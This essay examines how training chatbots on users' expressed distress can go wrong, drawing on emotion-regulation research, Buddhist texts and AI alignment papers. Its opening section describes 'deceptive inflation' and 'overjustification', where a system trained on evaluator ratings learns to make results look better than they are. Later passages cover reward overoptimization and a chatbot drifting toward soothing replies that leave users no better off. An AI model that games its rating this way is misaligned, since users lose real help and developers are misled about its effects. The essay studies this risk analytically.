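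The theory compares the true value of each course of events with the value the evaluator would expect after seeing only the visible part. Standard training on the evaluator's choices maximizes the expected value. Lang and colleagues prove that when this leads the system away from the best behavior, at least one of two problems must occur, provided that the same events always look the same to the evaluator. In "deceptive inflation", the evaluator overestimates the system's results by more than it would under the best behavior, and the system looks better as a result. In "overjustification", the system corrects an underestimate of its work at the expense of the work itself. A doctoral student does the same by spending the whole weekly meeting proving he has been busy, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

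The theory can be applied to the two replies if the true outcome is taken to be felt distress a week later and the evaluator assumes that users will stay as they seem tonight. After the soothing reply, the evaluator expects 4 and the truth is 8, so the result looks 4 points better than it is. After the opening reply, the evaluator expects 8 and the truth is 5, so the result looks 3 points worse than it is. A chatbot that moves from opening problems to soothing therefore meets the theory's definition of deceptive inflation. It also meets the definition of overjustification, because it removes an underestimate by making the outcome worse.

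A more skeptical evaluator could prevent this. Suppose she knows that the opening reply leads to 5. She also believes that calm at the end of a chat lasts the week with probability q and otherwise gives way to 8. She then expects 8 − 4q after the soothing reply, and prefers it only if q is above 0.75. A developer who scores the last message in effect assumes that q is 1 and never revises it.

Lang and colleagues use a definition of deception under which a system deceives if it systematically produces false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, whether or not it intends to. A chatbot that tells someone to get some sleep could meet this definition, even though "deceptive" sounds like a strong word for it.

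Their model omits two features of a conversation about distress. In the model, what the evaluator sees depends only on the state of the world, which leaves out cases where an AI system tells people how things turned out. The evaluator also has no changing emotional state, whereas a chatbot's user often supplies the rating herself, and the chatbot's words affect her mood while she decides on it. Both omitted features probably make a misleading score easier to produce.

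### Where the argument can fail

Masking may be hard to induce. Many people use chatbots because they don't have to hide their distress there, and someone typing alone has little reason to pretend. Telling a panicking person to calm down can also make her angrier, which lowers the score. The developer can make masking harder still by scoring a simulated character's feelings instead of the character's words, as RLVER did.

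Expressed distress may also track felt distress more closely than it does in the model. The one-fifth figure comes from assuming that masking varies twice as much as relief. If masking varied half as much as relief, relief would account for four fifths of a selected reply's advantage, and training on the score would be a reasonable way to help people. The argument alone can't establish which ratio is closer to the truth, and the ratio may differ between a user who is upset about a debt and one who is ashamed of something.

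The timing of the measure is, in principle, the easiest assumption to change. A developer who waited a week to ask the woman how she felt, and received an honest answer, would reward the opening reply for a drop of 3 points and the soothing reply for none. The same training process would then favor the better reply. But some users will not answer a week later, and the others will have been through many things unrelated to the chatbot.

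Finally, training may stop before the model learns the easiest way to raise the score. An algorithm can reinforce only the replies a model produces, and a model that starts out attentive may seldom produce a cold one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the true score rose before it fell, which implies that moderate training on a flawed reward can leave a system better than it was. To stop at the right moment, though, a developer needs a measure of felt distress other than the training score.

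## The case that showing less distress can be good for people

On a third view of the target, a drop in expressed distress can be valuable even if felt distress doesn't drop with it, contrary to the argument about masking. Suppose the woman with the $9,000 debt wakes the next morning still dreading the collector's calls. She keeps her voice level at breakfast so that her son won't worry, stays composed through a staff meeting, and then phones the card company and asks for a hardship plan without crying. She masked her distress all three times and would probably do so again.

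People who hold this view think hiding distress is often useful, though not always good. *The Importance of Being Flexible* (Bonanno, Papa and colleagues, 2004) gives the examples of a speaker who hides fear and a mediator who hides anger. It adds that people in very hard circumstances who can control how much distress they show may find it easier to keep their friends and return to normal life. Restraint may also stop a bad mood from feeding itself. *Emotional Expressive Flexibility and Mental Health* (Eilert and Mensah, 2026) cites experiments in which changing people's faces, posture or voices altered how they felt, although the size and reliability of the effect vary. But hiding an unpleasant emotion usually leaves the feeling about as strong, so the case for restraint depends mainly on its other benefits.

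Hiding emotion also has drawbacks. Bonanno and colleagues cite experiments in which people who hid their emotions had stronger bodily stress responses, remembered less of what they had seen and built less rapport with a conversation partner. They proposed that expressive flexibility, the ability to show more or less emotion as the situation demands, matters more than either showing or hiding emotion, neither of which is healthier in general.

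### Measuring the ability to show and to hide

To test this idea, the team recruited 101 New York undergraduates who had started college just before the attacks of September 11, 2001. The students filled in a symptom checklist in their first month and came to the laboratory one to three months later. Each sat in front of a camera and looked at sets of five pleasant or unpleasant pictures. The experimenters told the students that another student next door would sometimes watch on a monitor and try to guess their feelings, though no such student existed. For some sets, the experimenters asked them to show all their feelings as fully as possible, and for others to hide them all. For the rest, the experimenters said the monitor was off and asked them to behave naturally.

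Three raters who did not know the instructions then scored the recordings for expressiveness from 1 to 7. Scores averaged 4.3 when students tried to show their feelings, 2.7 when they thought nobody was watching and 1.5 when they tried to hide them. The researchers measured each student's ability to show emotion by how far the score rose above the student's unwatched score, and the ability to hide it by how far the score fell below. Flexibility was the sum of the two, which equals the difference between the student's scores when showing and hiding feelings.

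At the end of their second year, 87 of the students completed the checklist again. The more flexible students reported less distress, even after the researchers accounted for their initial distress. Adding flexibility to the statistical model raised the share of variation in later distress it explained from 11% to 18%. The ability to hide emotion contributed about as much as the ability to show it, and being much better at one than the other did not predict later distress. The raw scores look less favorable to restraint, because students who showed more emotion when asked to show it had less distress later, but how little they showed when hiding it was unrelated to later distress.

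The checklist was also a self-report, and a student who is good at hiding distress could hide it there as well. Westphal, Seivert and Bonanno (2010), in *Expressive Flexibility*, partly addressed this by asking two close friends of each of 50 students how well the student was doing. The students also logged stressful events every week for a year. Flexible students got better ratings mainly if they had been through a lot of stress, which is when flexibility should matter most under the theory. But friends, too, mostly see what a person shows them. The study also used a stricter measure of flexibility, subtracting the gap between the two abilities from their sum. This leaves twice the weaker ability, so nobody could score well just by being good at hiding.

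Later research has found smaller effects. Eilert and Mensah reviewed 29 studies totaling about 8,400 participants. Across nine of them, flexibility correlated with depressive symptoms at −0.14, so it accounts for about 2% of the differences in those symptoms between people. The correlation with anxiety was −0.13. Results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find the opposite. Most of the studies measured everything at one time, and 20 of the 29 asked people how well they could control their expressions instead of testing that ability. In one study, people who reported more control over displays of unpleasant emotion had more symptoms of depression, anxiety and stress.

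### People who show little grief

Clinicians long assumed that a widow who shows no distress is denying her grief, and many recommended therapy to help her work through it. Bonanno, Wortman and Nesse could test this assumption unusually well in *Prospective Patterns of Resilience and Maladjustment During Widowhood* (2004) because their data began before the loss. Researchers had interviewed 1,532 married people in the Detroit area, all from households where the husband was at least 65. They then used obituaries and death records to find those whose husband or wife had died, and interviewed them again 6 and 18 months after the death.

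About 46% of the bereaved had low depression scores before the death and at both later interviews. Only 11% followed the supposedly normal course, in which distress rises sharply and then fades. Another 10% had been depressed beforehand and improved afterwards, apparently because the death ended a long strain. Delayed grief, which the theory of denial predicts, was very rare.

The people with steadily low scores reported less avoidance and distraction than people with lasting grief did, which suggests they were not fending off their grief. About three quarters of them had yearned for their spouse at some point in the first six months, so most were not cold or indifferent either. They seem to have shown little distress because they felt little. This is good evidence that people who show little distress can be well, but it does not show that hiding grief helps anyone.

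Bonanno's earlier study of bereaved husbands and wives, *When avoiding unpleasant emotions might not be such a bad thing*, comes closer to answering that question. Six months after the death, the researchers identified people who reported little negative emotion while their bodies reacted strongly. These people had the mildest grief over the following months. They also had more physical complaints at first, though not by 14 months. The study could not show that avoiding negative emotion caused the milder grief, since people with milder grief may find negative emotion easier to avoid.

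The Detroit findings also have weaknesses. They rely on people's own reports of avoidance, and someone in denial may not report it. People also had to recall their early grief months later. Of the 185 people in the analysis, 161 were women, and the average age was 69. Older people tend to grieve less intensely, so the share who cope this well may be lower among younger people.

Another criticism came from within Bonanno's group. Coifman and Bonanno (2010), in *When Distress Does Not Become Depression*, pointed out that nobody had examined whether bereaved people's emotions changed with the situation. They measured the emotions of 48 bereaved adults as they talked about the loss and then about other matters. Diminich and Bonanno (2014) argue that people whose grief stays severe may be unable to adjust their emotions to the context. If so, we learn more about someone from whether her emotions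 suit the situation than from a low overall level of grief.

### Culture and the kind of emotion

How much hiding emotion harms people depends partly on their values. In *Emotion regulation and culture*, Butler, Lee and Gross (2007) compared American women who held mainly European values with women who combined European and Asian ones. Among women with mainly European values, those who habitually suppressed their emotions felt more negative emotion. The researchers then had pairs of women talk after an upsetting film and told some of them to hide their feelings. Among the women told to do this, partners saw those with European values as more hostile and withdrawn than those with mixed values.

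The difference was one of degree. Gross and his coauthors reported that suppressors with European values looked unresponsive about 15% of the time and those with mixed values about 11%, compared with 2% for women who were not suppressing.

Studies of mental health also disagree about how much culture matters. *Exploring Cultural Influences in the Associations Between Emotion Regulation and Mental Health* (Qiu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies that compared the effects of suppression in East Asian and Western groups. In eight, suppression was linked to worse mental health among Westerners, but more weakly or not at all among East Asians. In seven, including two of those eight, it was linked to worse mental health in both groups on at least some measures. Anger was an exception in one study, where suppressing it was linked more strongly to lower life satisfaction among Japanese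 participants than among Americans.

Other evidence also suggests that suppression may not be harmless in East Asia. *Impact of expressive suppression on subthreshold depression among college students* cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in China that linked suppression with depression. David Matsumoto, a psychologist at San Francisco State University, found that personality differences entirely accounted for the differences he measured in how Americans and Japanese regulate emotion. A developer who knew only a user's nationality would therefore have little basis for judging whether her silence is harming her.

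The link between hiding emotion and well-being may depend more on which emotion people hide than on where they live. In *Habitual Expressive Suppression of Positive, but not Negative, Emotions*, Yu, Haase and Chang (2023) analyzed seven samples from Taiwan and the United States, totaling more than 1,300 people and including one sample from MIDUS, a national study of Americans in midlife. Participants rated how far they agreed with statements such as "When I am feeling negative emotions, I make sure not to express them." Hiding positive emotion had a correlation of −0.26 with well-being, compared with −0.07 for hiding negative emotion. The pattern was similar in both places.

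This result favors the defenders of restraint, since a reward for lower expressed distress would encourage people to hide negative emotion, not joy. But the data are correlational, so unhappiness may lead people to hide their feelings. Yu and colleagues also suspect that the near-zero figure averages over situations where hiding distress helps and others where it harms. If they are right, a developer could learn little from the figure about a woman panicking over a debt.

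### How others judge restraint

Restraint can also improve a person's reputation. *Suppressing versus expressing anger influences person perceptions of warmth and competence* (2026) reports seven studies in which 2,613 people read short stories about someone who either responded angrily to a public confrontation or held the anger back. Participants judged those who held back to be warmer and more competent. The character's race or gender generally made no difference.

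Older research is less clear-cut. *Anger and Advancement Versus Sadness and Subjugation* (Tiedens, 2001) found that people grant more status to someone who shows anger than to someone who shows sadness, though this result doesn't compare anger with restraint. *Can an angry woman get ahead?* found that observers blamed women's anger at work on their character and men's on their circumstances.

Holding back emotion can make a worse impression face to face. Eldesouky and English (2023), in *The impact of suppressing and amplifying expressions on personality judgments*, had 164 pairs of students who were strangers talk to each other, with one member of some pairs suppressing their expressions. Partners rated the suppressors as less warm and less extraverted than people who behaved normally. One likely reason for the difference is that readers of a story know that the character is angry and is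 controlling it, whereas a stranger sees only a blank face. Hiding emotion in general may also look different from holding back anger.

### When the choice belongs to the user

A chatbot that assumed every calm user was hiding distress would also make mistakes. A widower might ask for help with a pension form and mention that his wife died in the spring. If he resembles the people in Detroit whose scores stayed low, he is not hiding anything, and Bonanno, Wortman and Nesse think such people are very unlikely to need or benefit from grief counseling. A chatbot that kept asking how he really felt would waste his time and might persuade him that something was wrong with him. Rewarding chatbots for drawing out distress wouldn't fix masking either, because a chatbot could raise its score by upsetting people.

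The research gives much less support to rewarding calm. In *Regulatory Flexibility*, Bonanno and Burton (2013) describe flexibility as reading the situation, having several ways to respond, and changing course when one fails. The woman with the debt can do this because she knows when her son is at the breakfast table and when, at one in the morning, nobody else is awake. A reward for lower expressed distress favors calm in both situations. It is like a version of the New York experiment in which students are always told to hide their feelings, although the students who did best could also show them.

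Many of the benefits of restraint also come from other people. The woman needs the goodwill of her employer and the clerk at the card company, and she wants to protect her son. Her situation with a chatbot is more like that of the students whose monitor was off. If the chatbot's replies teach her to hide her distress there too, she suffers the downsides of hiding it and gains almost nothing.

A defender of the score can answer that every setting influences how much emotion people show, so a chatbot cannot avoid influencing it too. In *Regulation of positive and negative emotion*, Snyder, Heller and colleagues (2013) surveyed visitors to Burning Man, a desert festival that encourages self-expression, and found that people reported hiding their emotions less there than at home. The change was mainly in positive emotions.

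Helping a user show less distress can still be what the user wants. If the woman types at 8:50 a.m. that she has a meeting in ten minutes and must stop crying, a chatbot that helps her look composed is doing what she asked. If she writes at one in the morning because she cannot tell anyone else, the same reply overrides her choice to talk about her distress. A score based on her last message would not distinguish between the two conversations. To tell them apart, a developer would also have to record what she wanted from each one.

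## The case for aiming at causes and long-term well-being

At one in the morning, the woman with the $9,000 debt may want something different from what she will be glad of a week later. On the fourth view of the target, a developer should care more about what she will be glad of later, and about what is causing her distress. This view is much older than AI. Buddhist texts contain a demanding form of it, and two groups of AI researchers published secular versions in 2026.

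### Dukkha as a disease with a cause

Gethin's *Foundations of Buddhism* describes the Buddha's teaching as the solution to a single problem, dukkha. Dukkha is usually translated as "suffering", though "unsatisfactoriness" is sometimes closer. In Access to Insight's *Dhammacakkappavattana Sutta*, a translation of the first sermon, the Buddha counts birth, aging, sickness, death and not getting what one wants as dukkha. He teaches that craving causes dukkha, that dukkha ends when craving does, and that the way to end it is the eightfold path, a training in understanding, conduct and concentration. Buddhaghosa's *Visuddhimagga*, a meditation manual from around the fifth century, compares these four truths to a disease, its cause, its cure and the medicine.

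A discourse that Anālayo translates in *Saṃyukta-āgama Studies* develops the comparison. The Buddha explains that a good physician can recognize a disease, find its source, choose the treatment and tell when the disease has gone for good. This is a stricter test than whether the patient feels better for the moment. Scholars disagree about whether the Buddha took the four truths from medicine, since no Indian medical text from before his time contains the four-part scheme. Anālayo thinks healers probably already used some simple version of it.

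In another discourse, *To Māgaṇḍiya*, the Buddha distinguishes relief from cure. A man with leprosy burns his sores over a pit of embers because the heat gives him a little relief from the itching, though it makes the sores worse. Once a doctor has cured him, he would resist being dragged back to the pit. The fire was always painful, but the disease had distorted his sense of it. The story is about sensual pleasure, but it also fits a user who seeks the same brief comfort every night while her problem gets worse.

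This story is consistent with the principle that sufferers know best, even though the sick man would have rated the embers highly, because he remains the judge and his judgment after the cure counts for more than his judgment before it. The Buddha goes on to make the same point with a man, blind from birth, who treasures a filthy rag because someone told him it was clean white cloth. When a doctor restores his sight, he sees for himself that he was deceived.

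### The two arrows

In *The Arrow*, the Buddha explains how a trained disciple differs from an ordinary person when both feel pain. The ordinary person grieves and beats his breast, as if someone had shot him with one arrow and then another. He suffers both the bodily pain and his anguish about it, while the disciple feels only the bodily pain. The Buddha adds that the ordinary person turns to sensual pleasure because he knows no other escape from pain.

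The discourse concerns bodily pain, so it applies only loosely to debt. Roughly, the debt and the collector's calls are the first arrow, and the hours the woman spends imagining ruin are the second. Her habit of expecting ruin is also a cause of her distress, so a chatbot that helped her break that habit would have treated a cause, even if she still owed the full $9,000.

The disciple has equanimity, though an observer could easily mistake him for a man hiding his anguish, since neither beats his breast. Researchers define equanimity as an even-minded attitude toward every experience, pleasant or not, according to *The Effects of Dose, Practice Habits, and Objects of Focus*, a study of 280,000 digital meditation sessions. *Exploring tranquility* uses the word to translate *upekkha*, a term from the Pali canon, the scriptures of Theravada Buddhism. Unlike expressive suppression, which changes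 what a person shows, equanimity changes how a person relates to the feeling, and someone who has it may still cry.

Equanimity is hard to measure. The meditation researchers scored it by how little a user's mood varied over five sessions, so a steadily miserable user could score as well as a steadily peaceful one. They also tracked mood itself, which would distinguish the two. A developer who rewarded steadiness alone would be replacing one flawed proxy with another.

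Buddhist practice does not exclude force altogether. In *The Relaxation of Thoughts*, the Buddha gives monks five ways to deal with thoughts of desire, aversion or delusion. A monk moves down the list only if the thoughts persist:

1. He turns his attention to something wholesome, as a carpenter drives out a large peg with a small one.
2. He examines the harm the thoughts do, until they disgust him like a carcass hung around his neck.
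3. He ignores them, as a man might close his eyes or look away.
4. He lets the thinking slow down by stages, like a man who is walking fast, wonders why, and slows, stops, sits and finally lies down.
5. He clenches his teeth and crushes his mind with his awareness, as a strong man overpowers a weaker one.

The fifth method resembles thought suppression, the deliberate effort to keep an unwanted thought out of mind. Tan points out in *Vitakka Santhana Sutta* that the Buddha had tried the same practice before his awakening, as a form of self-mortification. The recommendation is surprising because he rejects self-mortification in his first sermon. Its place at the end of the list suggests that it is a last resort, and the list concerns thoughts that feed craving and ill will, not distress in general. Rewarding an AI system for calm would not preserve this order, because training would favor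 whichever method made users sound calm soonest.

### An opt-in mode for long-term well-being

*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) makes a secular case that doesn't depend on a doctrine about craving. It argues that training on people's immediate preferences works for tasks such as coding, where users can quickly judge success, but works less well for relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals, where what people want to hear often differs from what helps them. It proposes that every provider offer at least one widely accessible mode optimized and evaluated for long-term well-being. Users could choose to turn it on, and the ordinary mode would remain the default.

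Well-being here means how much a conversation supports someone's functioning and life over the longer term. It can include pain, as with a woman in labor or an athlete who trains to exhaustion. The proposal has three principles. Developers should change the training objective to reward later results, such as less regret or steady progress toward a goal. They should let users choose from explicit roles. And they should avoid paternalism by stating the objective, justifying any pushback and letting the user overrule it.

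Applying the principles requires three choices, which Anderson and colleagues call When, Who and How. They argue that current training already involves these choices implicitly.

*When* refers to the time at which a developer measures success. Ordinary training relies on what a user endorses at the end of a reply. A well-being mode would use delayed outcomes, meaning how someone is doing days or weeks after a conversation. For the woman with the debt, these might include whether she sent the letter to the card company and whether she is sleeping.

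*Who* refers to the people whose interests count. If she asks for help with an angry message blaming her husband for the debt, her satisfaction with the draft is no evidence of how it will affect him. The proposed mode would limit harm to other people, protect shared facts and check whether the system challenges some groups of users more than others.

*How* concerns the role the assistant plays. As a "concierge", it would write the letter she asked for, and as a "collaborator", it would work through her budget with her. As a "coach", it could point out that she had asked three times that week whether the debt would ruin her.

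The coach's remark addresses reassurance-seeking, which means repeatedly asking others to confirm that things are all right and getting relief that soon fades. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking about a love interest's ambiguous signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer on any one evening, but repeating it for several weeks can delay an honest look at the relationship. Someone who grades each reply separately will never mark the answer down for this.

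### Why training drifts toward early signals

Rewarding later outcomes runs into the credit-assignment problem, which is the difficulty of working out which earlier actions led to a later result. Suppose the woman receives 40 replies from a chatbot over a week in which she also talks to her sister, gets paid and sleeps better. If she then reports feeling less distressed, training has to divide a single reward among the 40 replies, even though they may have caused little of the improvement.

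A rough calculation with invented numbers shows the size of the difficulty. Suppose that asking users about the letter, instead of soothing them, lowers their distress a week later by an average of half a point out of 10. Other events make the weekly scores vary with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. A common rule of thumb gives the number of answers a developer needs for each kind of reply to have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

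16 × (standard deviation / difference)² = 16 × (2.5 / 0.5)² = 400

If only one user in ten answers the follow-up, that means 4,000 conversations of each kind. If the soothing reply has a 2-point advantage at the end of the chat, where scores have a standard deviation of 2, the same rule gives 16 conversations of each kind. The developer would therefore detect the soothing reply's immediate benefit much sooner than its failure by the following week.

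A large company could easily collect 4,000 conversations to compare two broad styles. But training adjusts a model across a wide variety of situations, few of which will have enough late answers. Anderson and colleagues argue that training therefore optimizes for whatever signal is plentiful. Usage-based pricing and retention targets add to this pressure by rewarding longer use even when a user would be better off with less. Anderson and colleagues suggest several technical ways to credit late outcomes to earlier replies, but these methods also need validation.

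### Alignment myopia

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Google Research and Google DeepMind, extends the argument from individuals to society. It uses "alignment myopia" to mean a narrow focus on immediate preferences that neglects longer-term consequences, and contrasts the near-term value and long-term risks of AI for people's thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of agency.

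They argue that emotional comfort from a chatbot now can lead to dependence later. Someone used to a companion that rarely shows anger or needs anything may find human relationships harder to tolerate. They also acknowledge benefits, including less chronic loneliness among companion users who already have moderate social networks. Trials are needed to test whether comfort leads to dependence often enough to outweigh those benefits.

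Their social argument is more speculative. Public hardship has often produced shared grief and outrage, which bring people together and can lead them to act. Denton and colleagues warn that if people turn to private AI systems for comfort instead, the pressure for civic action may weaken. A debt collector that broke the law in its dealings with thousands of people might then face fewer complaints, because each of them had calmed down alone. The developer could not detect this effect in any one user's score, however long it waited to measure it.

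They also draw a lesson from recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on social media and video sites. Platforms found that clicks and likes often diverged from users' longer-term interests, so they began optimizing for "long-term value", which they mostly measured by whether users kept coming back. By that measure, the man who returned to the embers every night would have counted as a success. Waiting longer helps only if the developer then measures something closer to well-being.

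### Who decides what the causes are

A system that targets causes has to diagnose them, and its diagnosis can be wrong. In Access to Insight's *Sivaka Sutta*, an ascetic asks the Buddha about teachers who believe that past actions cause every feeling. The Buddha answers that people can know for themselves that feelings also come from bodily disorders, changes of climate and injuries. He concludes that these teachers claim more than they know. A chatbot that blamed every debt on overspending would make the same mistake with a user who owed money for surgery. The Buddha's own diagnosis is also open to dispute, since many people would reject the idea that craving causes their panic. Denton and colleagues note that standards of well-being vary between cultures.

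Anderson and colleagues reply that the user should choose. She turns the mode on, picks the role and can override the assistant or switch modes. When the assistant disagrees with her, it gives a short reason based on her stated goals or the evidence. These safeguards answer much of the objection, because they let her reject a diagnosis instead of having it shape the replies without her knowledge. Anderson and colleagues concede that opting in does not remove all paternalism, since defaults, labels and interface design can still steer people, and they want those choices audited.

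However, the power to overrule lets a wish in the moment prevail over an earlier plan. Suppose the woman chooses the coach on a calm Sunday afternoon, then switches it off on Tuesday night because a question about the letter upsets her. A defender of autonomy will accept that, since the alternative is a chatbot she cannot stop. But the developer must not treat every switch-off as a failure and train against it, or the coach will learn to avoid upsetting questions and the well-being mode will drift back toward pleasing people.

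### When a chatbot may let someone feel worse

In a discourse that Access to Insight publishes, a rival teacher sends Prince Abhaya to ask whether the Buddha would ever say things that upset people. The Buddha points to the baby on the prince's lap and asks what he would do if it put a piece of gravel in its mouth. The prince says he would take the gravel out, even if that drew blood, because he cares about the child. The Buddha says that he likewise will say unwelcome things, but only when they are true and beneficial and the time is right, and that he never says anything false, even if it would please people.

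By this standard, a chatbot could ask the woman about the letter, but perhaps not at one in the morning. It could not promise that everything will be all right unless it had good reason to think so. Comforting her so she can sleep tonight, then returning to the letter tomorrow, could satisfy the rule about timing.

The comparison gives weaker support for letting AI systems cause distress. The prince can see the gravel, whereas a chatbot hears one side of a story and may misjudge what would help. Adults, unlike babies, can also consent. The athlete is a better model because she chose the goal and can stop. Anderson and colleagues propose that an assistant start with a nudge, become firmer only gradually, and suggest outside help when the stakes are higher. If a user's distress grows or she loses sleep, the assistant should slow down and ask whether she wants a different mode.

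A developer could also excuse any bad conversation by saying it will help in the long run. Measuring delayed outcomes can guard against this if the developer decides beforehand when to measure them and what would count as harm. If users who felt worse right after a conversation are no better off by the chosen date, the developer can no longer use that excuse.

### Causes that no conversation can reach

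A chatbot cannot fix many causes of distress. It cannot pay the $9,000 or cure cancer. The Buddhist parable of the two arrows offers a partial answer, since someone can become less anguished about a pain that remains. But for people in poverty, this can become advice to accept what others could change. Buddhist tradition also treats poverty as a ruler's responsibility. In one story, a king fails to provide for the poor, and theft and killing follow.

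When a chatbot can't fix a problem itself, it can often help someone reach a person who can. It can explain a hardship plan, identify the benefits a family qualifies for or help a patient prepare questions for a doctor. A fair evaluation would compare the result with what would probably have happened without the conversation. If a developer instead rewarded only how well users were doing a month later, systems that served poor or sick people would look worse than systems that served healthy, well-off people.

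Even a perfect referral may not remove the cause of a terminally ill man's distress. If the system were rewarded only for removing causes, a conversation that left him less afraid would go unrewarded. Any sensible version of the view has to value such relief for its own sake. The developer then needs to know whether he really is less afraid, but has to rely largely on what he says and shows, and he may be hiding his fear to spare his family.

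## Whether hiding or pushing away distress leaves it intact

A dying man may hide his fear to spare his family. Hiding it may leave him just as afraid, calm him a little, or make the fear worse. The argument about masking depends on which of these usually happens. Psychologists have studied this since the 1980s by asking people in some experiments to hide what they feel and in others to stop thinking about something.

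### Keeping a straight face through a film

Gross and Robert Levenson developed the usual procedure for studying expressive suppression. A participant wearing sensors on her fingers and chest watches a short film while a camera records her face. The researchers tell some participants only to watch carefully, and others to behave so that anyone watching them would not know they were feeling anything. Afterwards all the participants rate their emotions, and coders who do not know which instruction each person received score the recordings.

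In studies that Gross and Levenson published in 1993, people who hid their disgust moved less and their heart rates fell, but other measures showed more activity in the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action. In *Hiding feelings* (1997), they showed 180 women a sad film, a neutral one and an amusing one. The half who hid their reactions showed less emotion during all three films. They also reported less amusement, so hiding a pleasant feeling seems to weaken it. Gross concluded from this work that hiding unpleasant feelings has little or no effect on them.

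Hiding reactions to the sad and amusing films also increased sympathetic activation of the heart and blood vessels. It had no such effect during the neutral film, which suggests that the strain comes from holding back an emotion rather than from keeping one's face still.

Gross's 1998 experiment with the amputation film compared hiding feelings with reappraisal, in which students tried to watch with detachment. Visible disgust rose by 2.3 points on the coders' scale among students who simply watched, 0.8 among those who tried to be detached, and 0.35 among those who hid their feelings. An observer judging by the students' faces would have thought hiding worked best, but only detachment reduced the disgust the students felt. Skin conductance, which rises with sweating, also increased more than twice as much among students who hid their feelings as among those who simply watched. Detachment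 did not measurably calm the body, but it may have made the film easier to bear, since none of the seven other students who asked to stop the film was in the detached group.

Later experiments mostly agree. Webb, Miles and Sheeran (2012), in *Dealing with feeling*, combined 306 experimental comparisons of strategies from Gross's model. A textbook table gives their average effects in standard deviations, where a positive number means that a strategy worked as intended:

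| Strategy | Feelings | Bodily signs | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing how one thinks about the situation, as in reappraisal | 0.45 | no reliable effect | 0.55 |
| Changing the response, as in hiding it | no reliable effect | −0.19 | 0.90 |
| Redirecting attention | no reliable effect | no reliable effect | no reliable effect |

Each row combines several techniques, so the figures are rough. But a developer who scored only behavior would rate changing the response at 0.90 and changing one's thinking at 0.55. Training on that score would favor changing the response, which brought no reliable relief.

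### Hiding distress from another person

People usually hide distress from someone, and the effects can be worse in company. Butler and colleagues tested this in 2003 with pairs of women who had never met. Each pair watched a 16-minute war documentary and then discussed it, and in some pairs one woman was told to hide her feelings. Bahl and Ouimet (2022) recount in *Smiling won't make you feel better* that these women felt more negative emotion during the conversation than women who reappraised or had no instructions. Their blood pressure rose, and so did their partners'. The partners also felt less rapport with them and less desire to become friends.

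In Bahl and Ouimet's own experiment, 164 women got to know a man whom the researchers had trained to be aloof. A third of the women hid their feelings, a third smiled throughout and a third behaved naturally. The three groups did not differ in reported mood, sweating or memory of what the man had said. But people who watched the recordings rated the women who hid their feelings lower on qualities such as friendliness, and rated the smiling women higher. The man's aloofness may explain part of the contrast with Butler's result, since a blank face disrupts a conversation less when the other person is unresponsive too.

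None of these women hid their feelings in writing. Someone who types "I'm fine" to a chatbot does not have to control her face or voice, so the physical strain may be much smaller.

### Two experiments in which hiding helped

Jones, Isaacowitz and Ayduk (2024), in *Conceal and Don't Feel as Much?*, found that hiding an unpleasant emotion can weaken it. Kara-Yakoubian (2024) describes their two studies in *Expressive suppression can effectively reduce negative emotions under specific conditions*. One reanalyzed data from 163 people aged 18 to 88, who moved a slider to show how bad they felt while looking at unpleasant pictures. Each person did this while reappraising, while hiding any reaction and, for comparison, while trying to regulate their emotions without being told how. In the other study, 234 students rated their feelings after each picture, and in the comparison condition they responded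 naturally. In both studies, people felt worst in the comparison condition, better when they hid their reactions and best when they reappraised. Among the students, hiding helped about equally with mild and disturbing pictures.

Earlier experiments could have missed such an effect because each participant followed only one instruction. People use rating scales differently, which can obscure a small difference between instructions when researchers compare two groups. This variation largely cancels out when the same people give ratings under both instructions.

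A calculation shows how much this matters. By the rule of thumb that gave 400 answers for the follow-up survey about debt, an experiment with 40 people per group, like Gross's, has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.63 standard deviations or larger. Suppose that hiding really lowers negative feeling by 0.15. Researchers would then need about 710 people in each group, or 1,420 in all. If each person instead follows both instructions, and the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.7, the number needed is

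16 × (1 − 0.7) / 0.15² ≈ 213

The effect and the correlation in this example are invented, but they show how a real effect could go undetected in Gross's study and still appear among 234 students.

Very large comparisons between groups also point to a small effect. In *Do Expressive Suppression and Cognitive Reappraisal Affect Memory?*, Greenaway, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with unpleasant pictures, each with more than 1,000 people. In one, people who hid their reactions reported about 0.13 standard deviations less negative feeling than the control group. In the other, the difference was about 0.10, which could have been due to chance.

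The comparison condition also affects what a result means. In the reanalysis by Jones and colleagues, hiding worked better than a general attempt to regulate emotion, perhaps because a precise instruction is easier to follow than a vague one. The students' results are stronger evidence that hiding works better than doing nothing, because their comparison condition was to respond naturally.

### When the rating is part of the display

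All of these feelings were measured by participants' own ratings, and a rating is itself a form of expression. Someone who has been trying to look unmoved may also understate her feelings when she rates them. Participants who follow every instruction in turn can also guess which ones are supposed to make them feel better.

The wording of instructions can add to the problem. Greenaway and colleagues told people in the hiding group that the task concerned "people's ability to control the way they feel", which may have encouraged them to give lower ratings. Jones and colleagues worded their instruction so that it did not ask students to change their feelings, which reduces the risk but cannot remove it.

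In the experiment where hiding lowered negative feeling by 0.13, the hiding group also reported more reappraisal than the control group, so some of their relief may have come from thinking about the pictures differently. Bodily measures are harder to adjust at will, but they don't settle whether hiding reduces distress, because the effort of hiding can raise arousal even when the feeling has eased.

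Even if the relief is entirely real, it is small compared with the change in how much distress people show. An effect of 0.13 on feelings is about a seventh of the 0.90 that Webb and colleagues found for behavior. The two figures come from different studies and measures, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it suggests that when a chatbot leads users to hide their distress, most of their apparent improvement will not be an improvement in how they feel.

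### The white bear

Someone who hides a feeling can still think about its cause, but thought suppression is an attempt to keep the cause out of mind. The woman with the $9,000 debt is suppressing thoughts when she tells herself to forget the collector's letter, and a chatbot encourages this if it tells her not to think about the letter tonight.

The psychologist Daniel Wegner based his test of thought suppression on Dostoevsky's remark that a person trying not to think of a polar bear will think of it constantly. In 1987 Wegner and his colleagues tested 34 people. Some of them first tried not to think of a white bear for five minutes, ringing a bell whenever it came to mind, and then deliberately thought about the bear. The others did the two tasks in the reverse order.

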